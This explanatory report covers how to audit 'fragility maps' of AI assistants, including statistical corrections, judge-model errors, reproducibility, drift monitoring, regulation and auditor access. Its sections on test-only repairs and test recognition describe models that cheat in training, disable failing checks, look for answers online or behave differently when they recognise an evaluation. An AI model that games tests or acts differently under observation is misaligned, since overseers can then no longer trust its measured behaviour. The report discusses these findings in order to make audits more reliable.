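Holm's method reduces the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. For each cell, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the stressor had no effect. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 35 cells, the smallest must be below 0.05/35, the next below 0.05/34, and so on, until one exceeds its limit and the auditor stops. If the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.004, the first two pass, but the third exceeds its limit of 0.0015. The method remains valid when cells share seed problems, if each p-value accounts for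 related tests within its own cell. *evalci* (2026) describes a small Python library that calculates confidence intervals and corrected comparisons from the results table testers already have.

The correction makes real differences harder to confirm. With 128 tests and accuracy near 80%, a cell must differ from a known baseline by about 11 percentage points to pass the first limit, compared with 7 without the correction. A cell that misses its limit may still be dangerous. If its failures include wrong instructions for cutting the power, the developers should run more tests on it.

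### Is the automatic judge right?

Many maps depend on a language model to score the answers. To check the judge, people label a sample of the same answers, and the auditor calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the accuracy that the judge reports:

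true accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Without this correction, an imperfect judge can make a system look less fragile than it is. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. If the assistant's true accuracy is 90% on ordinary questions and 70% under a stressor, its measured accuracy will be 84% and 72%. The true fall counts as a collapse by Golsefid's definition, because 70% is less than four-fifths of 90%, but the measured fall does not, because 72% is more than four-fifths of 84%.

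The correction adds uncertainty. If people have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the automatic judge scores a cell of 128 tests at 84%, the corrected accuracy is 90%, give or take about 14 points. Having people score all 128 answers would take less work and reduce the uncertainty to about 5 points. An automatic judge saves labour only when the same labels can be used for many cells or a very large number of tests. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

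Sharing labels is also risky, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* when comparing two models on biology questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one such comparison, a correction based on shared labels ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

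The same thing could happen between two cells of one map. Suppose the judge's specificity drops from 70% to 40% on answers to garbled questions, and the assistant gets half of these questions right. The judge will accept 75% of the answers. An auditor who corrects this figure with labels from ordinary questions will still get 75%, although the true accuracy is 50%. People therefore need to label some answers under every stressor, and ideally some at every severe level.

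### Cells that nobody tested

Readers can easily mistake an empty cell for a safe one, especially if the map shows failures in red and leaves everything else white. A simple remedy is to print the upper limit for every cell beside the number of tests:

| Results in the cell | What the map should show |
|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 tests | Below 0.1% |
| No failures in 60 tests | Below 4.9% |
| No failures in 5 tests | Below 45% |
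| No tests, but a surrogate model predicts 12% | Predicted 12%; not tested |
| No tests | Not tested; could be anything up to 100% |

An overall failure rate should also account for untested cells. If the assistant fails on 2% of questions in the tested cells, and 10% of real questions fall in untested ones, its overall failure rate could be anywhere between 1.8% and 11.8%. Averaging only the tested cells would give 2%, which is correct only if the assistant does equally well in the untested ones.

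### Can another team get the same result?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends starting with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much results vary by chance. If two teams each run 128 new tests on a system with 80% accuracy, their results will differ by about 10 percentage points or more one time in 20.

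An auditor should check at least a few important cells in two ways. Rerunning the original questions tests the software and the scoring, while running new questions written from the same instructions tests whether the result depends on the particular questions chosen. A map can pass the first test and fail the second. NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents.

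Reproducing a cell also requires the same system, which may be hard to obtain. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under the same model name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two companies may also run the same model with different amounts of compression. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, therefore asks testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and test code version, and to keep complete logs from both the model and the judge.

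Testers might overlook the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He asked it about unrelated matters, such as whether it would take more resources than a task needed. With reasoning on, its answers resembled those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. Its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. This was a single small model with a deliberately induced fault, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. But an operator who turns reasoning off to save money shouldn't rely on a map made with reasoning on.

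### Repairs that fit only the tests

Developers who know which cells an auditor will examine can repair those cells and neglect similar ones. They may do this without intending to deceive, because they use the map to decide where to work.

Kaplan describes 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues that comes close to showing this. A model learned to cheat during training on programming tasks, and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Kaplan's own 2026 result shows a similar gap between tested and untested conditions, although nobody had trained that model to pass the tests. The International Network also lists shortcuts models use to get good scores without solving the task, such as finding the answers online or disabling a failing check. None of this evidence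 shows how often developers repair only the cells they expect someone to test.

A partial remedy is to reserve some tests for the final measurement. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. It calls adjusting and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

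The auditor should hold back whole conditions from the developers, as well as individual questions. Suppose the developers reduce failures on superseded procedures from 26% to 4%. If the auditor secretly tests superseded wiring diagrams and finds that failures have fallen only from 25% to 22%, the assistant probably learned something about procedures rather than learning to check dates. Once the developers learn about the wiring diagrams, the auditor needs another hidden condition.

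NIST is trying this approach on a larger scale. In a programme that began in 2026, researchers contribute test data and developers submit models but can't train on the data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme started with only three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's road map, so it can't yet replace an auditor's own held-out conditions.

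### Systems that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan's review of the research cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that models can often tell, and Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models are better at it. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that a fragility map could be misleading for this reason. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

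However, recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models changed their behaviour little when they stated that they were being tested. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, although he couldn't rule out an effect. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the International Network points out.

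The most practical remedy is to draw tests from real use. An auditor could take a question that a technician asked last month, replace the current procedure with a superseded one, and send it through the ordinary tablet interface during working hours. If the assistant fails much more often on such questions than on equally difficult ones that look like an exam, the exam results are too optimistic. The auditor needs permission to use the logs and has to make sure that no technician receives the dangerous answer. Hua and colleagues had some success changing the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users, but this requires access most auditors don't have.

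### When does a map expire?

As Pan and colleagues warn, a change to the system or its surroundings can put a map out of date. How much to test again depends on the change:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model | The whole map, starting with unstressed questions |
| Prompt | Conflicting instructions, refusals and a sample of every other row |
| Tool | Tasks that use the tool, with and without faults |
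| Document collection | Superseded, missing and contradictory documents |
| User group | Conditions and harms that the map doesn't cover |

A retrained model counts as a new model, even if the retraining covered only a narrow subject. When a new user group only meets the existing conditions more or less often, the developers can keep the measured failure rates and change the weight given to each condition. But the new users may also make different mistakes or suffer different harms. The eating-disorder association intended Tessa to replace a helpline whose callers were increasingly in crisis, so tests with ordinary visitors to its website would have been a poor guide to how Tessa would perform with those callers.

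Replacing the judge also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A judge's errors largely cancel out when it scores the old and new systems in the same way, so developers who switch to a better judge should also use it to rescore the old answers.

Partial retesting works best with the same questions before and after the change. Suppose the developers edit the prompt and ask 200 questions again, and failures rise from 10 to 18. If they treat the two runs as unrelated samples, the rise could easily be due to chance. But if 10 answers went from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time if the edit had no effect. The retest should also include a random selection of cells that the edit was not expected to affect. If those get worse too, the developers need to repeat the whole map.

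### Monitoring for drift

Some changes happen without an announcement, such as when a supplier updates a model or the document office gradually falls behind. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring the system's inputs for unfamiliar questions, and its outputs for changes in refusals, human corrections and incidents weighted by severity. They also suggest watching for tool errors and unusual sequences of actions.

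Small changes are easy to miss if staff look at each week separately. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen answers every week and normally find 5 failures. Over the next four weeks they find 8, 9, 9 and 8. No single week is unusual by the 5% standard, but if nothing had changed, the chance of at least 34 failures among the 400 answers would be about 0.2%.

A running total can detect this kind of drift. Each week, the staff subtract seven from the number of failures and add the result to the total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. They raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit, which they set in advance by simulating weeks without drift. The limit has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare, so that people take alarms seriously. Someone who checks 20 signals every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get about one false alarm a week.

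If failures also rise on a fixed set of questions, the system has probably changed, but if they rise only on new questions, a change in the users or their documents is more likely the cause. The response should depend on how severe the failures are, from extra logging for wrong part numbers to suspending answers about live equipment.

### What official documents ask for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance with four functions. Govern covers accountability and change control, Map covers the setting where people use the system, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers repairs and other responses. A fragility map contributes mostly to Measure, but it depends on the other three because somebody has to describe the factory (Map), approve a new prompt (Govern) and act on an alarm (Manage).

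The framework also calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October 2026, sets out four stages for planning this: articulate and organise objectives, define and construct an assessment, apply it and measure, then synthesise and interrogate the results.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) reports that the draft deliberately provides no standard list of tests and that it warns that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests that anyone relying on the results should ask, "What didn't we test?" A fragility map with its empty cells properly marked answers much of this question, but it can't show conditions that nobody thought to list.

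Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their working life. Providers must state the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a fragility map, but a map would be a natural way to support a claim of robustness.

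These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. The maintenance assistant could be covered if it were, for example, a safety component of an electricity network, but almost certainly not if it looked up procedures for office printers.

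### Who audits, and with what access?

The developer's staff know the system best, but they have the most to gain from a good audit result. A buyer knows the setting where the system will be used, such as a factory, and can check whether the test conditions are realistic. An outside auditor is more independent, though perhaps less so if the developer pays for the audit and chooses who gets the next contract.

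In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and Lai (2026) tested a framework for outside audits by applying it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. Two systems and six expert interviews are too few to show how many problems it misses.

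What an auditor can establish depends on access:

| The auditor has | The auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Only the published map | Definitions, numbers of tests, intervals and empty cells |
| The tests, answers and scoring records | Labels, the judge and the calculations |
| Permission to query the fixed version | Reproducibility and held-out conditions |
| Control of a test copy's documents, tools and memory | How faults spread through the whole system |
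| Logs of real use | Whether the conditions and their frequencies are realistic |
| The model's weights | Some internal signs of drift or test recognition |

An auditor with access to the model's weights can still miss failures if the other parts of the system remain hidden. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. An auditor who examined only the language model would not discover how a passing complaint led to that report. Each company typically sees only the part it manages, so the buyer may have to require access for auditors in its contracts with all of them.
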